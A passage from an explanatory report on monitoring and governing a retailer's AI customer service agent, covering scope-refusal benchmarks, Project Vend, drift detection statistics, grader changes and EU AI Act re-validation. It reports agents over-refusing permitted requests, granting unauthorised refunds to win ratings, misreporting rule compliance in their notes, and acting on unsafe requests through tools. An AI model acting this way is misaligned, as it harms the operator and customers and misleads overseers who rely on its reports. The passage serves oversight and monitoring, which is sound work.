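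The retailer can measure the agent's real accuracy from its own records. If the agent reported 95% confidence in 500 past refund decisions and staff find that 430 were right, its real accuracy at that confidence level is 86%, which is below the threshold. Ordinary software can then apply the rule. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a similar customer service system, in which various signals can trigger a proposed handover and a fixed policy determines whether it happens. The retailer should check accuracy separately for each type of request, and again after changing the model.

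An agent can give a calibrated confidence figure for the wrong question. It may be 99% sure, correctly, that day 35 is too late for a return when the customer is making a warranty claim. The retailer therefore also has to measure whether the agent recognises requests it wasn't built to handle.

### Whether models decline work outside their purpose

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether 20 open models and six closed ones would stick to an agent's purpose. They wrote instructions for 21 agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, that listed what each should do and refuse. Each agent received permitted questions and 3,351 questions outside its purpose, taken from a general-knowledge exam. The researchers then had a language model disguise the exam questions as requests from the agent's field.

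The overall score combines the share of permitted questions the agent accepted, A, with the average share of plain and disguised questions it refused, R:

score = 2 · A · R / (A + R)

An agent that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero. These are the English results, in per cent, for six of the models:

| Model | Accepted permitted questions | Refused plain exam questions | Refused disguised ones | Score |
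|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that every model they tested is highly unsafe in this sense. That is fair for the open models but too harsh for the best two closed ones, which stronger models have since replaced. The remaining errors can still matter when an agent gets many requests. If an agent received 500 disguised requests a week, it would answer about 24 of them with Opus 4.1's refusal rate and 183 with GPT-5's.

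One mistake made the next more likely. In a test of the human resources agent, the researchers first gave each model a disguised question that it tended to accept. Refusal rates for other disguised questions then fell from 69% to 3% for Llama and from 93% to 29% for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model. This fits the results of the investment tests and is another reason to start a new session after a mistake.

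Two changes to the prompt helped. Adding a reminder after each message to return to the operator's instructions raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%. But the same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of permitted questions from 97% to 57%, which at the retailer would mean refusing thousands of ordinary requests. Asking the model to restate the request in its simplest form before responding raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions from 63% to 75% and barely worsened its other results. The retailer could try restating its warranty claims this way, since "screen failed after five weeks" looks less like a return than the customer's full message does.

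An exam question is much further from an agent's job than a warranty claim is from a return, and the test agents had no tools. Research in 2026 has moved closer to the retailer's problem:

- *AgentBoundary* (2026) gives agents matched tasks with the same tools and workflow, changing only the facts that make an action authorised or forbidden. This catches both wrongful refusals and wrongful actions. The retailer could pair a customer who returns a dented kettle with one who wants to keep it.
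- *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models often refused an unsafe request in chat but carried it out when they had a tool. In the worst cases, the gap reached 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The retailer has to check payments as well as replies.
- *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether security agents stay within a client's stated limits, and found large differences between models of almost equal ability. A newer model's higher capability score is therefore no assurance that it will respect a scope.
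- *Steering to Say No* (2026) tested models that read images. When only the prompt told them to decline questions outside their scope, some refused almost none. Customers who send photographs of damaged goods may expose the same weakness.

### Project Vend

Customers can also push an agent off its goal without asking for anything unusual. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, to have an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products.

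Employees persuaded Claudius to issue many discount codes, then to let other customers apply them to prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube had started a run of orders for metal goods, which Claudius priced without research and sold below cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

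Claudius refused requests for dangerous items, but the shop lost money. A model that turns down harmful requests may still agree to expensive ones. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up customer records and collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions.

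The shop did much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. A retailer that tracked only discounts would have counted this as a success, so it should add up everything the agent gives away, including refunds and store credits.

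Anthropic thought the compulsory checks were among the most effective changes. It also thought the AI chief executive might even have been a hindrance, because that agent ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. It is unclear how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, and employees were also tiring of asking for deals.

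Unfamiliar requests still caused trouble. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Nobody had thought to forbid either action, but a list of permitted tasks would have excluded both.

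### Handing over in time

A handover can come too late to help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent on standard requests and took over when necessary. The researchers matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker had handled alone.

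When software escalated a chat because the request was beyond the agent's ability, the chat took 19% longer, but ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as when workers handled chats alone. When it escalated because the customer was already frustrated, the chat took 41% longer, ratings fell by 0.93 points out of five and repeat contacts rose by six percentage points. Workers also put less effort into those cases. They did better when they stepped in on their own initiative, which was usually earlier. Which chats escalated, and when, was not random, so some of the difference may come from harder customers.

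The retailer's agent should therefore hand over a warranty claim as soon as it recognises one, rather than argue about return windows until the customer gets angry. It should also make it easy for customers to find out how to reach a person. Some US states are passing laws that guarantee customers access to a person, according to Elliott's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026).

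### Reading requests as evidence of demand

Refused and handed-over requests show what customers have come to expect. The agent should record a reason each time. *CHAP* suggests categories such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies and lack of authority, and treats a high rate as a possible sign of missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits. The retailer's weekly log might look like this, with hypothetical figures:

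| Request | At launch | Now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 600 | 620 | Steady demand for a task nobody has tested |
| Faulty refurbished phones | 0 | 240 | A new product has created a new task |
| Advice on what to buy | 40 | 260 | Customers treat the agent as a general assistant |
| Refunds a few days late | 150 | 310 | Customers expect a longer window, or the shop explains it badly |
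| Ordinary returns, handed over unnecessarily | 90 | 95 | The agent is too cautious, or a tool is failing |

The phones and the shopping advice make up 5% of the 10,000 weekly conversations. Neither is on the permitted list, so both count toward the 2% limit in the scope record, and exceeding that limit forces a review. A rise in requests for late refunds is no reason to pay them, but the retailer could show the return date more clearly at checkout. Whether the agent should take on any new task is a separate decision that needs its own tests.

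The log omits every request the agent misread and answered anyway. To estimate how many there are, staff can read a random 200 of the 7,000 conversations the agent finished alone. If six were outside its scope, the weekly total is probably around 210, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. The retailer should also count customers rather than messages, because one customer's AI agent could submit the same request dozens of times.

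Satisfaction scores can't replace this work, because customers like getting things they aren't owed. Suppose 200 customers a week ask for late refunds averaging $40. They give 2.3 stars on average if the agent declines and 4.8 if it pays. If all 10,000 customers leave a rating, paying would raise the weekly average by 0.05 stars and cost $8,000. A manager who saw only the score would think the agent had improved. If the score influences the agent's behaviour, the agent may learn to pay, as one did in the simulation by Shao and colleagues. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* relays a CNBC report that a real customer service agent granted unauthorised refunds to win positive reviews.

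Customers can also give low ratings to an agent that did its job. On Taobao, chats that the AI resolved on its own were rated 0.86 points lower than similar chats handled by workers, although customers were no more likely to come back about the same problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's style of communication. Only 17% of all chats in the experiment received a rating.

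The retailer can still learn from ratings if it first checks whether each decision was right, then compares ratings only among similar cases. Among late returns that the agent correctly declined, a higher rating probably means the agent explained the rule better or offered to connect the customer with a person sooner.

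## Detecting drift in live use

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported incidents, found that goal drift appeared in an agent's accumulated results rather than in any one exchange. The retailer therefore has to count events across many conversations and know how large a change in the counts would be unusual.

### What to watch

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a shop with 10,000 conversations a week.

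| Signal | How soon it can reveal a problem | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, such as a refund after the return window | Minutes, if software checks every payment | Rules that software cannot express, and errors in the order database |
| Tool use: how often the agent looks up orders or pays refunds, and in what order | A day or two | Wrong decisions that leave the pattern unchanged |
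| Handovers and the reasons for them | A few days | Cases the agent should have handed over but finished alone |
| Request mix | About a week, because demand varies from day to day | Requests the agent misread |
| Correct outcomes, judged by staff on a random sample | Several weeks | Rare errors, and harm that emerges later |
| Complaints | Days to months | Customers who gave up, or who received more than they were owed |

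The agent's own case notes are not on the list, because agents often report that they followed rules they had broken.

A change in either direction can be a warning. Fewer handovers might mean that the agent has improved, or that it has stopped recognising warranty claims. The sequence of actions matters too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses a refund agent to distinguish how often an agent takes each action from the sequence it follows. An agent that pays a refund before checking the customer's order takes each action the same number of times as one that checks first.

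### Measuring a shift in the agent's actions

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of an agent's outputs over time, because a benchmark score describes only one moment. Suppose 5,000 of the retailer's weekly conversations concern returns. In the baseline, the agent looks up the order and does nothing else in 60% of them, pays a refund in 30% and hands over the other 10%. This week, refunds have risen to 45%, while lookups alone have fallen to 50% and handovers to 5%.

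The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used to compare models' wording, can combine these changes in one number. If q_i is the old share of action i and p_i is the new share, the divergence of the new mix P from the old mix Q is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

= 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.60) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.30) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.10)

= −0.0912 + 0.1825 − 0.0347 ≈ 0.057 nats

A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

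Whether a divergence of 0.057 is large depends on the number of conversations. If nothing has changed and the conversations are independent, the divergence across three actions exceeds about 3/n in 5% of samples of n conversations. That threshold is 0.0006 for 5,000 conversations, so chance alone would almost never produce 0.057. With only 50 conversations the threshold rises to 0.06, and the same divergence could easily be due to chance.

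This check can detect the shift much sooner than the spending ceiling. At an average of $40 per refund, the new mix raises weekly refunds from $60,000 to $90,000, so the ceiling in the scope record would stop the agent only at the end of the week. The limit for one day's conversations about returns, about 700 of them, is roughly 0.004, and the shift would exceed it on the first day.

The divergence doesn't show why the mix changed. The agent may have learned from its notes that refunds earn high ratings. Or the head of returns may have approved a 60-day window for Christmas gifts, so customers the agent used to turn away now get refunds and fewer of them ask for a person. Either cause could move the shares from 60/30/10 to 50/45/5 and produce the same divergence of 0.057.

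An alarm should therefore prompt the retailer to look for the cause. The retailer first checks whether an approved change has taken effect, then whether all the extra refunds are for orders it was meant to cover. If they are all for Christmas gifts, the new rule probably explains them, but it doesn't explain refunds on ordinary orders from 40 days ago. The retailer should narrow or withdraw the agent's scope only if it confirms drift.

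### Choosing a baseline

An agent's results vary even when nobody changes it. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes seven runs of an unchanged research agent on the same 18 questions. The agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria, a range of 12 percentage points. An operator that compared only the best and worst runs would have mistaken this variation for a serious decline.

Customers' questions vary even more in a live shop, because of sales and holidays. The limit of 3/n allows only for chance, so many ordinary weeks would exceed it. The retailer can instead calculate the divergence for each of 20 ordinary weeks and use the largest value as its limit. If the next week is also ordinary, it has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of exceeding that limit.

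The baseline should stay fixed until the retailer approves a change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that a baseline that keeps updating can absorb slow degradation. If refunds rise by one percentage point a week and lookups fall by the same amount, the first week's change produces a divergence of only 0.00025 nats. A monitor that compared each week with the previous one might never raise an alarm, even though refunds would rise from 30% to 45% in 15 weeks.

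### How many conversations to review

The mix of actions can stay the same while the decisions get worse, so staff also have to review conversations. Suppose 95% of outcomes were correct in the baseline, and the retailer wants to detect a fall to 92%, which would mean 300 more wrong outcomes a week. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.92, the number of reviews is:

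n = [(z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

= [(1.645 · 0.218 + 0.842 · 0.271) / 0.03]² ≈ 380

Here z_α and z_β are the values of the standard normal distribution that correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

At five minutes each, 380 reviews take about 32 hours. If staff review 95 conversations a week, they need four weeks, and the agent makes 1,200 additional mistakes in that time. The calculation treats the 95% baseline as exact. If the retailer has to estimate the baseline from a sample of the same size, it needs about 830 reviews from each period.

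Purely random sampling wastes effort when the problem affects only one kind of request. Suppose requests for late refunds make up 3% of conversations, and the agent's accuracy on them falls from 95% to 60%. Overall accuracy drops by only about one point. But if staff review ten of these requests and raise an alarm if they find three or more errors, they have an 83% chance of detecting the drop and about a 1% chance of a false alarm.

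*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same effect when it simulated a decline in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when a strong grader checked 30% of the items, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of checking.

### Too many alarms

Tracking more groups and signals also produces more false alarms. If the retailer runs 20 independent checks a week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week without drift is:

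1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Staff who investigate a false alarm in 64% of weeks will probably start ignoring alarms. Real signals overlap, so the exact figure would differ, but false alarms would still be a problem.

The retailer could lower the false-alarm rate of each check to 0.25%, which brings the weekly total down to about 5%. The review of outcomes would then need about 780 conversations instead of 380. Or it could act only when the same check fails two weeks in a row, since 0.05² is also 0.25%. That delays the response by a week and is unsuitable for rule violations, because the scope record already requires a review after any refund outside the rules. Marín and Chaudhary designed a monitor that measures divergence separately for tool calls and outcomes and corrects for the number of checks (*Governing What You Cannot Observe*, 2026), but they have not yet tested how well it works.

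Testing the same signal repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. Li reran a standard test at the 5% level after each new score, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

In Li's alternative, the monitor starts with an imaginary $1 and repeatedly bets that scores have changed, at odds that would be fair if they had not. If nothing has changed, the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20 is good evidence of a change. The retailer can check the monitor as often as it likes without adding to its false alarms.

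### When the grader changes

A fall in scores may come from the people or software doing the scoring. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. A reviewer who joined in May scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer. As a result, the raw average showed almost no trend, although scores adjusted for the difference between reviewers rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The adjustment was possible only because the two reviewers worked on the same batches.

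The reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and very little about events, such as a frozen video. The retailer should therefore ask its staff whether the agent opened the order before paying, rather than whether it was careful. The retailer should still include one question about their overall impression, because in a version of the interview agent that micro1 tested before release, that score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores barely changed.

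Since staff can't read 10,000 conversations a week, an operator may use a language model as a grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three such models on research proposals. One new version was more lenient. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote specific comments on each one. They recommend testing a new grader with about 200 calls on known examples, then choosing the remedy:

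- If all scores have shifted but their order is the same, recalibrate them.
- If the order has changed, score the old cases again with the new grader.
- If the grader no longer distinguishes good work from bad, don't use it.

The test has to use the kind of material the operator works with, because the version that failed on proposals still worked on code. Between full tests, a smaller check can catch many changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), regrading the same 20 essays revealed four of five shifts between versions.

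Li uses the same idea to tell whether the grader or the agent has changed. People label a fixed set of examples, and the current grader keeps scoring them alongside the live work. The agent can't affect these examples, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter grading instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

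If the live scores and the fixed examples both raise an alarm at about the same time, Li's rule is to attribute the alarms to the grader. That is sensible, because a changed grader makes the live scores unreliable. But if the retailer's agent gets worse in the same week as a grader update, anyone following the rule will miss the agent's decline. Staff should regrade that week's conversations before dismissing the alarm.

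*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can stop agreeing with people when the cases change. Fixed examples can't reveal this problem either. The retailer's instructions may lead its grader to approve every correct refusal of a late return. When customers start writing about broken refurbished phones, the grader may wrongly approve refusals of their requests too, while still scoring perfectly on last spring's examples. Staff therefore need to label some new conversations every week.

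### Outcomes that arrive late

If the agent wrongly refuses a warranty claim, the customer may take ten weeks to prove it. The retailer should therefore group complaints by the date of the conversation, not the date they arrive. Suppose each week's conversations eventually lead to 100 complaints, but only 20 arrive within seven days. The latest week will then show a fifth as many complaints as older weeks, even if the agent performed no better. To compare weeks fairly, the retailer should count only the complaints that arrived within seven days of each conversation.

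Complaints can also provide a check on the reviewers. At micro1, support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical issues, which is consistent with the improvement in the adjusted scores. Comparing the two categories controls for changes that affect both, such as user growth. The retailer could compare complaints about refunds with complaints about courier damage.

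Reviews become less useful as they age. Much of the interview agent's measured change came between the releases that micro1 had logged, and the largest single jump came seven weeks after the previous release. The cause could have been an unlogged change, an update by the model's supplier or a different mix of applicants. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new reviews, micro1 could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as the largest effect of any release. The uncertainty range is one to 21 weeks, so five weeks is not a rule for other companies. Still, the estimate gives the retailer a good reason to review some conversations every week, rather than only after it changes something.

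### Published drift detectors

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures of how much an agent's behaviour has changed. Measures of the agent's responses make up 30% of the index, tool use 25%, coordination with other agents 25%, and a group that includes human intervention and new kinds of error 20%. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index falls below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

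Some later papers treat Rath's results as evidence about real agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes the index as measuring degradation but does not mention that Rath simulated the degradation. Marín and Chaudhary mention the simulation but cite it under the heading "Anchoring to observed data".

All 847 workflows in the original paper are simulated. Task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, a drop of 36.7 percentage points, which Rath reports as a 42% reduction from the starting level. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how agents drift, so they don't measure how often real agents drift. Rath is partly responsible for the confusion, because the limitations section refers to financial services data and 18-month observation windows as if they came from companies. The paper also uses three different thresholds for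 drift: 0.85 for its onset, 0.75 for an alarm, and 0.70 for comparing drifting systems with stable ones.

A combined index can also hide the change that matters most. If all three measures of tool use fell to zero while the others stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, and the alarm would not go off because it triggers only below that value. Tracking the signals separately avoids this problem. After one release of the interview agent, Zhang and Esposito found that conversations were better structured but critical failures had risen by 4.7 percentage points.

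Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, look for drift in an agent's written reasoning. Software turns each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If g is the average vector of approved examples and p is the average of recent ones, the drift is:

D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ · ‖p‖)

The result is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. In principle, this measure could detect an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but now does so for different reasons. However, Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not match its real reasons.

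Their detector flagged all seven drifting agents in a test and none of the other ten. But they used artificial vectors instead of a language model, and pushed the seven agents' vectors well away from the approved average. Those agents drifted 3.3 to 8.3 times as far as the alarm limit, while the others stayed at or below about 0.9 times the limit. Because no drifting agent was near the limit, the test doesn't show whether the detector would catch gradual drift in a real agent.

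Their result on false alarms is more useful. One way to set a limit is to split 500 approved examples into halves and measure the usual difference between them. But the live check compares all 500 examples with only 100 recent cases, and an average over 100 cases varies more than an average over 250. This made the limit too strict, so it flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk group instead of the intended 5%. An operator can avoid this by repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the approved examples and measuring how much they differ.

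Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a governance framework from the model risk team at the bank Barclays, add a separate baseline for each goal. Suppose half of the retailer's 5,000 return conversations are questions about the rules and half are requests for a refund. The agent treats them differently:

| Type of conversation | Lookup only | Refund | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the rules | 95% | 0% | 5% |
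| Request for a refund | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Both, when three quarters are refund requests | 42.5% | 45% | 12.5% |

The last row could describe the weeks after Christmas. Its divergence from the baseline is 0.064 nats, more than the drifting agent's 0.057. But the agent handles each type of conversation exactly as before, so a comparison within each goal shows no change.

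Separate baselines can also expose drift sooner. In the baseline for customers who only ask a question, the agent never pays a refund, so even a few such refunds would stand out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would then be infinite, because the baseline share of refunds is zero. MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares the old and new mixes with their average.

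An approved rule change would still raise an alarm, because the agent's behaviour changes while its goal stays the same. The method also depends on identifying the goal correctly. If the agent labels a warranty claim as a late return, the software will compare the agent's behaviour with the wrong baseline.

MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Gemini models wrote the scenarios and the agents' logs, and graded the results. The main results cover the whole framework, so they don't show how well the comparison by goal works. Wang and colleagues accept that MI9 still needs testing on live systems.

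### NIST's findings and the limits of privacy

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by NIST in March as AI 800-4, held three workshops with government and outside experts and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the experts' comments and extracts from the papers by theme. The result is a record of what people find difficult, and it doesn't test any monitoring method. It divides monitoring into six categories:

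| Category | A question for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still make correct refund decisions? |
| Operations | Do the order database and payment system respond reliably? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the agent's answers and know how to reach a person? |
| Security | Can a hidden instruction in an email trigger a payment? |
| Compliance | Does the agent follow consumer and privacy law? |
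| Large-scale impacts | Does the agent treat some groups of customers worse than others? |

Most of the gaps related to drift are in the first category. The experts lacked accepted ways to set a baseline and to decide how far an agent may depart from it. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare with live results, partly because these answers can arrive late or not at all. How often to monitor remains an open question. The retailer can base the frequency on the possible loss, checking payments continuously and answer quality weekly.

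Monitoring can also invade customers' privacy, because their conversations with the agent include addresses and sometimes accounts of illness or bereavement. Rao and colleagues cite a trade-off between privacy and detail, and note that even times and descriptions of activity may help to identify someone. Passing logs that contain personal data to another company, such as the supplier of an AI grader, can raise legal problems.

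Most of the retailer's signals don't require anyone to read a conversation. Software can record the action, amount, product category, rule version and reason for handover, and leave out the customer's words. But if the agent mistook a warranty claim for a late return and refused it, the record would look correct, so staff still have to read a sample of messages to find these mistakes. The retailer can remove names and addresses from the sample first, limit who may open it, and delete the text after the review while keeping the scores for later comparisons. If it wants to keep full conversations as fixed examples for its grader, it can rewrite them with invented customers and have staff confirm that the correct decision hasn't changed.

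## Deciding which changes require re-validation

After a change, the retailer has to decide how much of the evidence it gathered for launch still holds. It can re-validate the whole agent after every change, re-validate it on fixed dates, or scale the testing to the harm the change could do.

### Every change, a calendar or consequences

Validating every change is the most cautious policy, but it is expensive. The retailer's launch tests contain 1,050 cases. If staff need five minutes to judge each one, a full run takes about 88 hours, or $2,625 at $30 an hour. A retailer that makes ten edits a week to its help articles, instructions and tools would spend more than $26,000 a week on testing. Its staff would soon be tempted to rush the tests, or to leave known faults alone because each fix would require another full run.

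Re-validating on a fixed schedule makes testing costs predictable, but faults can continue until the next test. Suppose an agent wrongly pays out $5,000 a week after a model change and monitoring misses it. With a full test every 13 weeks, the fault lasts 6.5 weeks on average and costs $32,500. But scheduled tests also catch changes nobody recorded, such as an unannounced update by the model's supplier.

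To validate by consequence, the retailer compares the cost of testing with the loss it might prevent. Let q be the probability that a change introduces a fault the tests would catch, L the weekly loss from that fault, T the number of weeks before monitoring would find it anyway, and V the cost of the tests. Testing pays for itself when:

q · L · T > V

Suppose a fault would cost $5,000 a week for four weeks, or $20,000 in total. The probability q that a corrected spelling mistake causes this fault might be 0.001, so a full re-validation run would prevent an expected loss of only $20. For a new model, q might be 0.3, and the expected loss of $6,000 would exceed the run's $2,625 cost.

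The formula's weak point is that the retailer can't reliably estimate q for a change it has never made before. The formula also leaves out harm that is hard to price, such as showing one customer another's address. Asking which tasks a change could affect is easier, since staff can usually answer that.

### A three-level rule

The retailer can sort changes into three levels:

- Level 1: The change cannot alter any decision, payment or statement of fact. The retailer records it and releases it.
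- Level 2: The change can alter outcomes, but only for tasks the retailer can list beforehand. It tests those tasks and the protected tasks closest to them.
- Level 3: The change could alter tasks nobody can list beforehand, gives the agent a new purpose, task or power, or loosens a limit. The retailer re-validates the whole agent and approves it again before release.

If staff can't agree on a level, they should use the higher one. Here is how the rule sorts six changes:

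| Change | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the refund confirmation template | 1 | The model never reads the template, and the amount comes from the payment system |
| Shorten the return window for electronics to 14 days | 2 | Only electronics returns change |
| The order database switches from purchase dates to delivery dates | 2 | The error could affect many decisions, but staff can list the tasks that use the date |
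| Tell the agent to be warmer with upset customers | 3 | The model reads the instruction in every conversation, and it may affect refunds as well as tone |
| Replace the model | 3 | Any behaviour may change |
| Let the agent decide who may pay by instalments | 3 | The agent gets a new purpose and a new power |

The instruction about warmth is a single sentence, and a full run for every such edit would be wasteful. The retailer could release these edits together once a month, with one run for all of them. If the run fails, though, staff have to find out which edit caused the problem.

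The rule also has to cover cases where nobody at the retailer changes the agent. When warranty claims for refurbished phones push unlisted requests above 2% of traffic, the retailer should run a level 2 test of whether the agent recognises these claims and hands them over. If monitoring confirms drift but staff can't find the cause, they can't list the affected tasks either, so the case belongs at level 3.

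The person who wants to release a change shouldn't choose its level alone. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, recommends review by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. At the retailer, the owner of the affected rule could confirm the level. For a new model, that means both the head of finance and the head of returns.

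Small changes can also add up, so the retailer should compare every version with the last one it fully validated, for the same reason that it keeps its monitoring baseline fixed. If the largest allowed drop is one percentage point, ten changes that each lower the score by half a point would all pass when compared with the previous version, but the third would fail when compared with the last validated version. The retailer should still re-validate the whole agent at least once a year to catch changes that nobody recorded or that staff assigned to too low a level.

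### The EU's test for substantial modification

The EU's AI Act contains a legal version of this decision. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, which develops such a system and puts it on the market or into service, must first carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A company that only uses the system is its deployer and has fewer duties.

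CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, explains when a later change requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) calls such a change a substantial modification and defines it by two conditions:

substantial = not planned in the first assessment AND (affects compliance OR alters the assessed purpose)

The law then treats the result as a new system. The provider may not have to repeat every test, because the Commission's general guide to EU product rules lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect.

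Article 43(4) applies the first condition to systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider set out in its first assessment and documented are not substantial modifications, but they must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

It is hard in practice to tell which modifications are substantial. CERRE gives the example of a company that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the company also uses it to assess current staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the company uses the tool for all its vacancies, retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off with a setting the supplier provides. Lowering the cut-off needs no new code or data, but it can change the risk to applicants.

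CERRE argues that routine updates should generally fall outside the test for substantial changes, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. It suggests that regulators consider periodically checking whether many small updates have together become substantial. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes this paper, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow test. But the periodic checks would close the most obvious loophole, which is making a substantial change through a series of small updates.

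Judging each system separately can also miss problems that a change to one system causes in another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second system bases its alarm thresholds on the first one's risk scores. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable. The retailer could have the same problem if it sorts handovers by the reason the agent records. A new model might label warranty claims differently, causing the unchanged sorting software to send them to the wrong queue.

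The support agent that pays refunds up to $100 is not high-risk, so this test doesn't apply to it. The retailer's own rule is stricter in one respect, because it puts a new model at level 3 even if the retailer planned the replacement long ago. A provider of a high-risk system may avoid a new assessment by including the planned replacement in its initial assessment. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment.

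*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among the Commission's plans for 2026. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June, and there was no sign of a published text by late November. The Commission has moved faster on other items on the list. On 19 May it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Act Update*. It has also asked for comments on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Until the guidelines on substantial modification appear, providers have to interpret the definition themselves and should record their reasons.

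### When a new purpose makes a deployer the provider

Suppose the retailer sells in the EU and lets customers pay in four monthly instalments. A payment company decides who qualifies, and the agent only explains the terms. A manager then suggests letting the agent decide, based on the customer's order history and a few questions about income. The only technical changes needed are a paragraph of instructions and access to one more tool.

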